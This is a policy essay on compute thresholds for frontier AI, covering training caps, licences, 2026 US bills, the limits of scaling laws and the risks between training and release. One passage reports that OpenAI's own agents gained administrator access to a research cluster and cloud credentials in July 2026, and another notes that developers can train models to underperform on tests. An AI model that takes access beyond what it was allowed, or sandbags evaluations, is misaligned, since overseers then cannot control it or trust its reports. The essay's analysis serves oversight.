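Belfield's international version would apply the same approach to countries. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set common safeguards and check that each country applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips. A registry would give each chip a unique identity so that inspectors could trace it.

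The strictest proposals would forbid training runs above a certain size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button. Most of its mechanisms come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who studied how countries could verify and enforce an agreement on advanced AI. The proposal bases the limit on compute because tests of dangerous abilities miss dangers that nobody has thought of. A panel of experts could still use tests to lower the limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed.

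Al Ramiah and colleagues quote two figures that regulatory proposals often use, 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster. A cluster of that size would need about 101,000 H100s at peak speed and could perform 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is therefore cautious as a trigger for closer scrutiny, but as a hard cap it would forbid training a model with as much compute as GPT-4 today.

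| Proposal | Threshold | Trigger | Government's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer check (Egan and Heim) | Total operations, which the government revises regularly | A customer's use of rented chips | Demand reports, deny access |
| Notification (Belfield) | 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | A planned run | Record the run |
| Licence (Belfield) | As for notification | A planned run | Attach conditions or refuse |
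| International agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | As for the national rules | A country's import of advanced chips | Withhold chips |
| Cap (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Other proposals use 10^25 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster | A run or cluster above the limit | Prevent the run |

A government could combine a cap with a lower threshold, above which inspectors would watch the run and could pause it.

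Al Ramiah and colleagues would like the chips themselves to enforce the cap. One design that Ansari reviews puts 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, which hold an allowance of calculations and subtract from it as the chip works. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. But nobody has built a working prototype, and by one estimate development would take 18 months to four years, and the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, such a cap would be ready between about 2032 and 2034. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that companies could cross critical danger thresholds in 2027 or 2028. If that forecast is roughly right, any cap in place by then will have to depend on licences, export controls and inspectors.

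### The proposals of 2026

Calls to slow down became common in the autumn of 2026, and many came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies called for a slowdown in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to the news agency ANI (September 2026), he proposed that companies take in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Outside evaluators who work within a company are part of development-stage oversight. Companies could coordinate their pace through compute, by agreeing to limit the size of their training runs, or they could agree on release dates instead.

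At the United Nations in September, President Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described the technology as a race that America was winning, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Later that month he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies. It is voluntary and relies mainly on auditors inside and outside the companies, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). An executive order he signed in June created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Under both measures, companies still decide whether to train a model.

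The most ambitious bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before development and need approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also describes approval before deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads the bill as requiring a permit for any work on advanced AI. He reports that the department's secretary would have complete access to companies' infrastructure, including data centres, and would decide what counts as advanced, using a threshold that could change over time. How much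 oversight the bill would impose before training therefore depends largely on rules that have not yet been written.

The central ban in Sanders and Casar's bill is on superintelligence, which their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines by what a system can do, such as matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks. Nobody can measure that in a model that doesn't exist yet, so to stop a company from developing such a system, officials would need something they can observe beforehand. Compute is the obvious candidate.

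Sanders had already backed a bill to limit compute directly. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction and upgrading of all AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. A halt would be easy to enforce, because inspectors can see a building site, but it would be poorly targeted. Companies with large data centres could go on training frontier models in them, while a company that needed a new one to serve ordinary customers would have to wait.

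Two bipartisan bills would let the government act in an emergency. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power could stop a training run, but the required finding will be hard to make before training has produced anything to examine.

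The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass before the end of the year, uses compute only to decide which systems it covers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a system is covered if its training cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will rise automatically when measured in FLOP. The revenue test excludes unreleased models, including the OpenAI model involved in the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

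The November 2026 elections improved the prospects of such bills, but passing them still won't be easy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, doubts that rules strong enough to slow frontier AI development could get that many votes at present. He thinks a narrower rule might, one requiring companies to secure their model weights against foreign governments before training more powerful models. Lau and colleagues expect states may move faster than Congress.

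Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, the Commerce Department requires licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An operator that already has the chips may also need a licence before it starts to serve such a company. To comply, the operator has to know who its customers are and how much compute they use, which is most of what Egan and Heim proposed. The administration accepts compute controls on Chinese customers but resists binding oversight of American developers.

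### What prevention costs

The simplest objection to stopping a training run is that most models would probably have done more good than harm. Supporters of AI expect it to bring medical advances, and Casar shares that hope. Crowell & Moring also mention proposals for public-private partnerships that would use AI to detect attackers and repair software flaws. If a regulator blocks a model that is good at finding such flaws, neither attackers nor defenders can use it.

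Refusing a run leaves existing models in use, so society loses the improvement from one model to the next. Postponing the run costs even less. Take the illustrative values from the rule for forbidding a run, where one unit is worth $500 million and a dangerous model has a 5% probability. Suppose a delay takes one unit off the value of a safe model but gives the developer time to cut the chance of escape from 0.3 to 0.02. The expected cost of the delay is about 0.9 units, so the delay is worthwhile if a dangerous model would do more than about 72 units, or $36 billion, of damage. The threshold for an outright ban was 434 units. This assumes that the developer uses the time to improve its security. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is cautious about new regulation but calls short delays to complete safety tests a reasonable compromise.

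Critics also fear that licences would protect the largest firms. Belfield replies that only very rich companies can afford frontier runs anyway, and that compliance would add only a small fraction of the cost of a run. Heim and colleagues also expect a limited effect on competition, because their measures apply to jobs costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

The reply is weaker for competition among the large firms. A cap set below the size of existing models would protect their owners, because no newcomer could legally train a model as large. A cap set at the size of the largest existing model would let rivals catch up while the leader waited. Customer checks are also a problem when the cloud company competes with its customer. Google, for example, rents compute to Anthropic and develops rival models, so if Anthropic's declaration passed through Google's cloud business,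 Google would learn what Anthropic planned. To avoid this, a developer could declare its plans only to the regulator, and the cloud company could report only the customer's identity and chip-hours.

The most common objection in Washington is that China would keep going while America waited. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Sanders answered that Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Gorbachev. Until there is an agreement, the objection is strong against a long American pause but much weaker against security requirements. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If so, every unprotected American training run also helps China, and a rule delaying the run until the weights are secure would preserve an American lead.

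Strict rules in one country could also push developers to train elsewhere, so Heim and colleagues consider adoption by several countries essential. Export controls give America some influence over where large training runs can happen, but Ansari warns that this influence will shrink as chip manufacturing spreads.

Any compute rule needs accurate figures, and governments mostly rely on what developers report. Ansari found no independent technical check on reported training compute in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom. Cloud records would help, but a customer can split its work among providers. If the developer in the example split its run evenly among four cloud companies, each would see 0.75 × 10^26 FLOP, and none would see a run above 10^26. Egan and Heim therefore want cloud companies to work with each other and with the government to prevent evasion. The H100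 chip counts its own operations, but its designers intended the counters for debugging, and someone determined to cheat could probably tamper with them.

Finally, a regulator has to decide before anyone can test the model. Lorica doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand these systems. Lorica also asks how a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors, would treat a coding agent that only tidies up a training pipeline. These are good reasons to be wary of refusing permission to train when the decision depends on a fine judgement about a model that doesn't exist yet. They are weaker reasons to oppose conditions on training, which can be worth imposing even when the danger is small and poorly understood.

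Using the same illustrative values, suppose a dangerous model would do $1 trillion of damage, and security measures that cut the chance of escape from 0.3 to 0.02 cost $250 million. Requiring those measures is worthwhile once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.1%. Forbidding the run, when the developer could secure it instead, is worthwhile only above about 3.3%. A regulator that can't tell whether the probability is 0.2% or 2% can therefore justify requiring the security measures but not a ban.

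## How well does training compute identify dangerous models?

A regulator that only wants developers to protect their model weights doesn't need to know exactly which models will be dangerous, but it does need some way to tell which planned models deserve attention. Before training, it has little to go on except how much compute the developer plans to use, and researchers disagree about how well that identifies dangerous models.

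### The case for a compute filter

Heim and Koessler's detailed 2024 defence of compute thresholds starts from the links between compute and harm. A model trained with more compute usually makes fewer errors when it predicts text, and models that make fewer errors usually have more abilities. A model with more abilities can do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. People also rely more on capable models, so a failure affects more people.

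Compute is also convenient for regulators because it is easy to calculate, it is available before training, and a cloud company can check it. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. Test scores are easier to manipulate, since a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test while it keeps the underlying ability.

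Each link in the chain from compute to harm is imperfect, though. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody has measured the real figures, but Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy.

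Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should decide only which models get scrutiny. A developer that crosses the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine the safeguards. They argue that in general a crude measure should trigger light duties that a regulator can later lift, while a more precise measure can justify heavier ones. They make an exception for precautions such as strong security during training, as long as the developer may relax them if the model turns out to be harmless.

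Other regulators also use thresholds to decide when closer oversight is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a platform doesn't become harmful at exactly that size.

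This modest role for compute is widely accepted. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute thresholds, capability thresholds (measured levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards) and limits on estimated risk as tools with different functions that can't replace each other. Bommasani and colleagues likewise advised California not to rely on compute alone. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article in Transformer, argues that a filter is also fairer, because without one a government concerned about dangerous abilities would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which only the largest companies could easily afford.

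### What scaling laws predict

The belief that compute tracks capability rests mostly on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fitted to the results of past training runs. A scaling law relates the compute, the amount of data and the number of weights to the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

Accuracy improves steadily but slowly as training compute grows. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. By this measure, accuracy grows with about the 1/20th power of compute. Ten times as much compute improves accuracy by about 12% (10^0.05), and doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much compute (2^20). The two best-known thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so a model trained at the higher one would be about 12% more accurate than a model trained at the lower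 one if everything else stays the same.

A small improvement in loss can come with a large change in what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that OpenAI's early models in the development of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and that performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that count an almost correct answer as wrong. The article responds that success in the real world is often all or nothing too. For example, an attacker gains little from a program that almost gets into a network.

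Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that scaling laws can't support the use regulators make of them. Researchers have shown that the laws hold only for pre-training loss. They often fit the laws to fewer than 100 models, and extrapolating far beyond the data magnifies small errors. Some abilities do scale predictably, such as writing code, where performance has followed a fairly steady curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many others have improved erratically. Heim and Koessler concede much of this and mention tasks on which models got worse as they grew, although still larger models recovered on some of these tasks.

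Training compute is good evidence that the next model will be better than the last, but poor evidence of what it will be able to do. That makes any particular threshold hard to defend. Hooker complains that none of the policies with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP justified the choice. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) does quote a rationale for the European figure, that people did not yet understand the abilities of models above it well enough. In the same year, Heim and Koessler put existing frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^25 covered those models and one of 10^26 covered only later ones. On this reading, a threshold marks the limit of people's experience with models rather than the point where models become dangerous, and it has to move as that experience grows.

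The link between compute and capability has become less reliable since then. Transformer could still claim in its article that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and it suggested, as an example, a threshold between the compute of GPT-4 and the larger amount that people expected for GPT-5. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5, and the research group Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. A threshold between those two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

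OpenAI's spending on a training run as large as GPT-6 Astra's suggests that scale still matters to developers. But no public estimates of training compute exist for the leading closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't check whether the most capable models are still the ones that took the most compute. A regulator that required developers to report their compute could check this and learn how useful compute was for filtering models.

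### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's best-known evidence is a set of comparisons between small and large models. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, despite having only 4.5% as many weights. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average of the best daily scores from models with at most 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. Hooker credits cleaner data and better training methods and designs, which make models more capable for the same compute.

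These comparisons count weights rather than training compute. A model with a tenth of the weights takes the same compute to train if it is trained on ten times as much text. Newer small models are often trained on much more text than older large ones, so the gap in compute can be much smaller than the gap in size. Falcon and BLOOM also don't appear among the models that Heim and Koessler named as above 10^25 FLOP in July 2024, a short list that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The comparisons show that methods improve quickly, but not that a small model matched the best models of its own time, which would have to happen for a well-placed threshold to miss the frontier.

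*The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises a later essay by Hooker, *On the slow death of scaling*, but still mainly compares Llama-3 with Falcon and Aya with BLOOM. Comparisons of frontier models, such as GPT-5 with GPT-4.5, would support the argument better.

Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which develops models and published the primer on her critique. Rules with compute thresholds could affect Cohere, which is a reason to check the critique's claims, though most of them have held up. Heim and Koessler complain that Hooker lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Hooker would keep compute as one measure among several in an index of risk, while Heim and Koessler would use it as a first step and let other measures decide everything after that. They disagree about whether a single crude number should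 be enough to bring a model under scrutiny.

Hooker's alternative is a threshold that adjusts automatically. A regulator would rank the year's models on the index and examine the top 5% to 10%. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median, so the line moves when wages rise. The predictable number of cases each year would help a new agency build expertise. But the regulator would examine a fixed share of models whether or not any were dangerous, and small, harmless releases would increase the number it had to examine by adding to the total. The larger problem for compute-stage oversight is that an index that includes test scores can rank finished models but not training runs that haven't started.

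### Harmless models above the threshold

When Hooker wrote in July 2024, no model on the market met the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and only a handful met the European one of 10^25. She worried that thresholds would have little practical effect. The European threshold now covers too many models. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at the scale of GPT-4, which Belfield estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number added each year also rising.

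Many models above a compute threshold will be fairly harmless. Some developers use a lot of compute because their methods are inefficient, and some use it on abilities that have little to do with catastrophe. For example, a model needs extra compute for each language it serves, so Hooker fears that a single threshold penalises developers who try to serve more of the world. Training compute also doesn't reflect safeguards. If two developers use the same amount and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, both models fall on the same side of the threshold.

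How much this matters depends on what the threshold triggers. Suppose one of the 81 models forecast above 10^26 FLOP were dangerous and the regulator couldn't tell which. Each model would then have about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. With the illustrative values from the previous section, security measures are justified above 0.1% and a ban above 3.3%, so 1.2% is enough for security measures but not for a ban. With one dangerous model among 165, the probability falls to 0.6% and the conclusion is the same. If a tighter filter left only ten candidates, including the dangerous one, the probability would be 10%, high enough to justify banning all ten. The more models a threshold catches, the weaker the case for heavy restrictions on all of them, unless the number of dangerous models grows just as fast.

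Notification is a small burden for a developer, so a category containing many models is tolerable for that purpose. It is more of a problem for testing, because the regulator has to find staff to read 165 sets of results, and the few worrying ones may get less attention than if there were only ten sets.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

Developers will complain when a harmless model falls above the threshold, because the extra scrutiny takes time and money. A dangerous model below the threshold gets no extra scrutiny, and people may not notice the mistake until the model has done harm.

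**Specialised biology models** are the hardest case for a general threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, narrow tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and data quality matters much more to their abilities. President Biden's executive order tried to address this with a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. By early 2024 xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it sixfold, but Hooker saw no clear sign that it or its peers were riskier than earlier models. Galactica-120B could also work with biological sequences, but it probably didn't fall under the biology threshold because it was trained mainly on other material.

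A lower threshold wouldn't help much. Many laboratories can afford 10^23 FLOP, so a regulator would have to supervise a large part of academic biology, with little evidence that more compute makes these tools more dangerous. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense here. A rule based on the training data or on what the tool can design would probably work better, though officials would need biologists to apply it.

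Distilled models fall below a compute threshold because most of the compute behind their abilities went into training the parent model. Models built by extending an existing one fall below it for the same reason. If the earlier model was near the frontier, though, it was probably above the threshold, and a regulator that examined it would know, before any copies appeared, roughly which abilities might spread. The gap is more serious if the earlier model's weights are public or its developer never reported it. A compute threshold can therefore give regulators early warning that an ability might spread through distillation, but it can't stop the spread.

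**Post-training** adds abilities that pre-training compute doesn't reflect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin, and thought it unlikely that post-training could advance a model by several generations. That was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

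A regulator can count that compute too, as the European Commission does, and as Transformer's article suggested when OpenAI's o1 first made the problem obvious. But this only partly solves the problem. Researchers have years of data on how much extra pre-training compute improves a model, and far less on reinforcement learning, where the same amount of compute may improve a model's mathematics a great deal and its other abilities very little. Developers also find it harder to declare the total in advance, because they may decide during post-training to continue for as long as the model keeps improving.

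**Computing at the time of use** is the route to better performance that a training threshold can't include, however compute is counted. A model can reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best, without changing its weights or adding to the compute used to train it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces published results in which performance was still rising after a 10,000-fold increase in compute at the time of use. If enough extra computing can lift a model trained below a threshold to the level of one above it, the threshold no longer separates them.

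However, according to the essay, a model at GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing, because the gains level off until researchers find a way to extend them. Extra computing is also expensive. A developer pays for training once, but somebody has to pay for extra computing every time the model does a difficult task, so few people can use an ability that depends on it heavily. This expense helps against ordinary criminals, but much less against a government's hackers, who may need only one good answer and can afford it.

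Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and British practice, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to computing at the time of use. Adding one would be difficult, partly because, as the essay on inference scaling points out, such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The essay suggests keeping the 10^26 FLOP threshold and adding a lower one. Cloud companies would also find computing at the time of use harder to monitor than training. A customer who trains a frontier model is large and easy to identify, while people and programs use finished models through enormous numbers of small requests, and monitoring those requests raises privacy questions.

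Heim and Koessler recommend choosing the training compute threshold by looking at complete products such as ChatGPT, with all their tools and techniques, instead of the bare model. The threshold then accounts for the methods typical at the time, but not for methods invented later or information that users give the model while using it. Hooker thinks such information makes total training compute irrelevant in some cases.

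### How a fixed threshold ages

Even a perfectly chosen threshold would go out of date, because algorithmic efficiency rises. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. If it rises by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP to produce today will take

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

after t years. The requirement falls tenfold when g^t = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln g

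The article on the role of compute thresholds cites research in which better algorithms contributed the equivalent of doubling compute every nine months, or g ≈ 2.5 per year. That estimate is several years old, and the present rate is not settled. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found only a few studies of the subject and no agreement on which measure of performance to use. Threefold and sixfold annual gains are reasonable lower and upper values for planning.

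| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a 10^26 FLOP capability needs 10^25 | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | about 2.5 | about 6 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | about 2.1 | about 4 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | about 1.3 | about 5 × 10^23 |

Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2026 because it thinks models above it could help someone make a pathogen. By late 2028, or as early as the start of that year, a developer could train a model with the same ability using a tenth of the compute and have no duty to report it. The government would need to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, at a time when far more companies could afford runs of that size.

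Cheaper chips also lower the cost of reaching a given capability. Heim and Koessler report that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years for the chips used in AI. Combined with 3-fold annual efficiency gains, this cuts the cost about 4.2-fold a year. A model that cost $70 million to train would cost about $4 million two years later, or about $1 million with 6-fold annual gains. These figures assume that dangerous abilities follow the same trend, but the efficiency estimates come from general measures of performance, and nobody knows whether knowledge of pathogens gets cheaper at the same rate.

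At the same time, Heim and Koessler estimate that the training compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs go from meeting a fixed threshold to exceeding it tenfold in about 1.7 years. As a threshold ages, it catches more models that are ordinary by current standards and misses more that would have seemed alarming when it was set.

It isn't obvious whether a regulator should raise or lower the compute threshold. Lowering it keeps it tied to the same capability but brings in universities and small companies. Raising it keeps the workload manageable but leaves out models with all the abilities the regulator originally feared. Heim and Koessler add that a given ability can become less dangerous over time, for instance if defenders use AI to repair software faster than attackers can exploit it. They treat the rate of efficiency gains as the upper limit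 on how fast the threshold should fall. If better understanding shows that models at the threshold are safe, the threshold should rise.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish between two effects of better algorithms. Access widens because more people can afford to reach a given level of ability, and the frontier rises because the largest developers use the better algorithms too. So a new dangerous ability will usually appear first in one of the largest runs and reach smaller developers later. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, an ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP comes within reach of a developer with 10^24 FLOP after about 4.2 years. With 6-fold yearly gains, it takes about 2.6 years.

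A compute threshold that rises with the frontier can catch the first model with a dangerous ability. This gives the government a few years to prepare before the ability spreads, perhaps by stockpiling vaccines or fixing the software that an attacker would target. A rising threshold can't stop the spread. To do that, a government would have to keep lowering its threshold until it was supervising thousands of small training runs, and the detection methods that work for data centres would fail long before then. A rising threshold is therefore the better use of compute as a filter, as long as the government uses the delay to prepare.

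The threshold could rise automatically if it were tied to the largest run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute. Heim and Koessler mention this option but rightly want regulators to be able to override it. If one company raised the record from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 10^27, and a rival planning a run of 5 × 10^26 would no longer have to report it, even though its model would be no safer than before. The rule also fails if the largest run is secret.

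### What else could a regulator measure?

Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms, so a fixed threshold based on it would not become outdated as algorithms improve, if regulators could measure it. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as GPT-4's has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's standard. But nobody can know how efficient a new method is until the developer has trained a model with it, and the result depends on the choice of performance test. A developer would also have to disclose methods that it regards as its main commercial secrets. Heim and Koessler think the measure suits companies' internal use but advise against it for regulation.

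A regulator could instead assume an average rate of progress and lower the threshold on a fixed schedule, so that developers would know the threshold years in advance. This would work for a developer with typical methods but miss one with an unusually good idea, whose model the regulator would most want to review.

Spending is easy to estimate before a run because the developer needs a budget. But it is a worse guide to capability than compute, because chip prices change too. With 3-fold annual efficiency gains and the chip trend above, the cost of a given capability falls tenfold in about 1.6 years, while the compute it requires takes about 2.1 years to fall as much. Discounts and shared hardware also leave the true cost of a run open to dispute. A spending threshold makes most sense as a way to spare small firms, which is a legitimate aim but a different one from finding dangerous models.

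The number of users is a good guide to some risks after release, because a failure can hurt more people when more people use the model. But a model has no users before training, and a thief or a careless employee can do harm with a model that has never had a customer. A model's revenue has the same weakness. The company's total revenue is known in advance, but it only measures the company's wealth.

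Capabilities are closest to what regulators care about, and Heim and Koessler rate them above compute as a guide to risk. But regulators can't test capabilities until a model exists, and forecasts of a planned model's capabilities are unreliable. How far regulators can trust the tests is a separate problem. Some versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to cover models with abilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer's article calls this a bit of a fudge. The clause closes a gap on paper, but a developer planning a small training run can't be sure it will apply until the run is finished.

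| Measure | Known before training? | Main weakness as a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the developer's plans | Ages as algorithms improve; leaves out computing at the time of use |
| Spending on the run | Roughly | Ages faster than compute |
| Effective compute | No, only a forecast | No agreed way to measure it |
| Capabilities | No, only a forecast | Needs a model to test |
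| Users | No | Says nothing about theft or internal use |
| Revenue from the model | No | As for users |

The number of weights and the amount of training data are also known before training, but training compute reflects both. Compute is therefore the best basis for a decision at that stage, largely because better measures don't exist yet.

Other measures can later correct a compute threshold's mistakes. A law could use compute to decide who must report a training run and protect the weights, then apply the same duties to any finished model that reached a given test score, whatever its compute. Someone would have to choose which small models to test, since testing all of them would bring back the burden the threshold was supposed to remove. Incident reports could help with that choice. Bommasani and colleagues value them because officials don't have to name a danger in advance to hear about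 it. Reports from users could therefore direct testers to a small model that the threshold had missed, though only after people had started using it.

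## What can go wrong after training starts and before release?

A model can do harm while the developer is still building it. Somebody can steal the weights, or employees can misuse the model. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, can interfere with outside systems during training or testing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the same three dangers.

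In the rule for forbidding a training run, a single number, q, stood for the probability that a dangerous model escapes control before a release test. If the three dangers are independent of each other,

q = 1 − (1 − t)(1 − s)(1 − a)

where t is the probability of theft, s the probability of serious harm through staff use and a the probability of serious harm by agents. Suppose each is 10%. Then q is about 0.27. A developer that cuts the chance of theft to 1% and does nothing else still has a q of about 0.20, while cutting all three to 1% brings q down to about 0.03. The values are only illustrative, and in a real company one hole in the network could make all three more likely at once. But they show that protecting the weights against thieves deals with only part of the problem.

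### Theft of the weights

The five-level security scale that Belfield recommends to regulators comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) wrote for RAND. They identified 38 ways of attacking model weights and sorted attackers into five classes by resources such as skill, money and infrastructure. Each security level should roughly withstand the class of attacker with the same number.

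| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level hackers in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The world's most capable state-level hackers, when the weights are a top priority |

A developer at level three could stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. This gap matters because a government is the thief most likely to have enough chips to run a frontier model at scale. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for data centres that could plausibly defeat the strongest attackers, whose expertise it puts years ahead of public knowledge. Developers' current security can be much weaker. According to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still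 keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, although the speaker expects developers to move them into data centres.

Someone who steals a checkpoint before post-training gets a model that hasn't yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The developer still has its own copy, so the theft may go unnoticed. A lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that the weights are secure.

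Wiblin considers Chinese theft of American weights possible, but it is still only an allegation, and he doesn't point to a particular theft. He thinks it would give the Chinese government more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has. OpenAI has documented weaknesses in its own defences. In July 2026 its own AI agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters and reached stored cloud credentials, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents started inside OpenAI's systems, as a dishonest employee would, so the episode is more relevant to level three than to level five. It is evidence against the hope that leading companies had reached level three.

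Thieves can also steal the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the framework to these methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Methods are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. Stealing them weakens compute-stage oversight, because a thief with better methods may be able to stay below the compute threshold.

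### Use inside the company

Companies usually use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. During this period a model has far fewer users than after release, but each of them can do more with it. Staff versions often have access to company code and fewer safeguards, so an employee could get the model's help with a crime, and a bad change the model makes to the code could affect later models.

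California, New York and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice all require companies to plan for these risks, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. Companies' own policies have been slower to cover them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models it has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. A model used only for research may therefore never go through the full process.

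### The breach of Hugging Face

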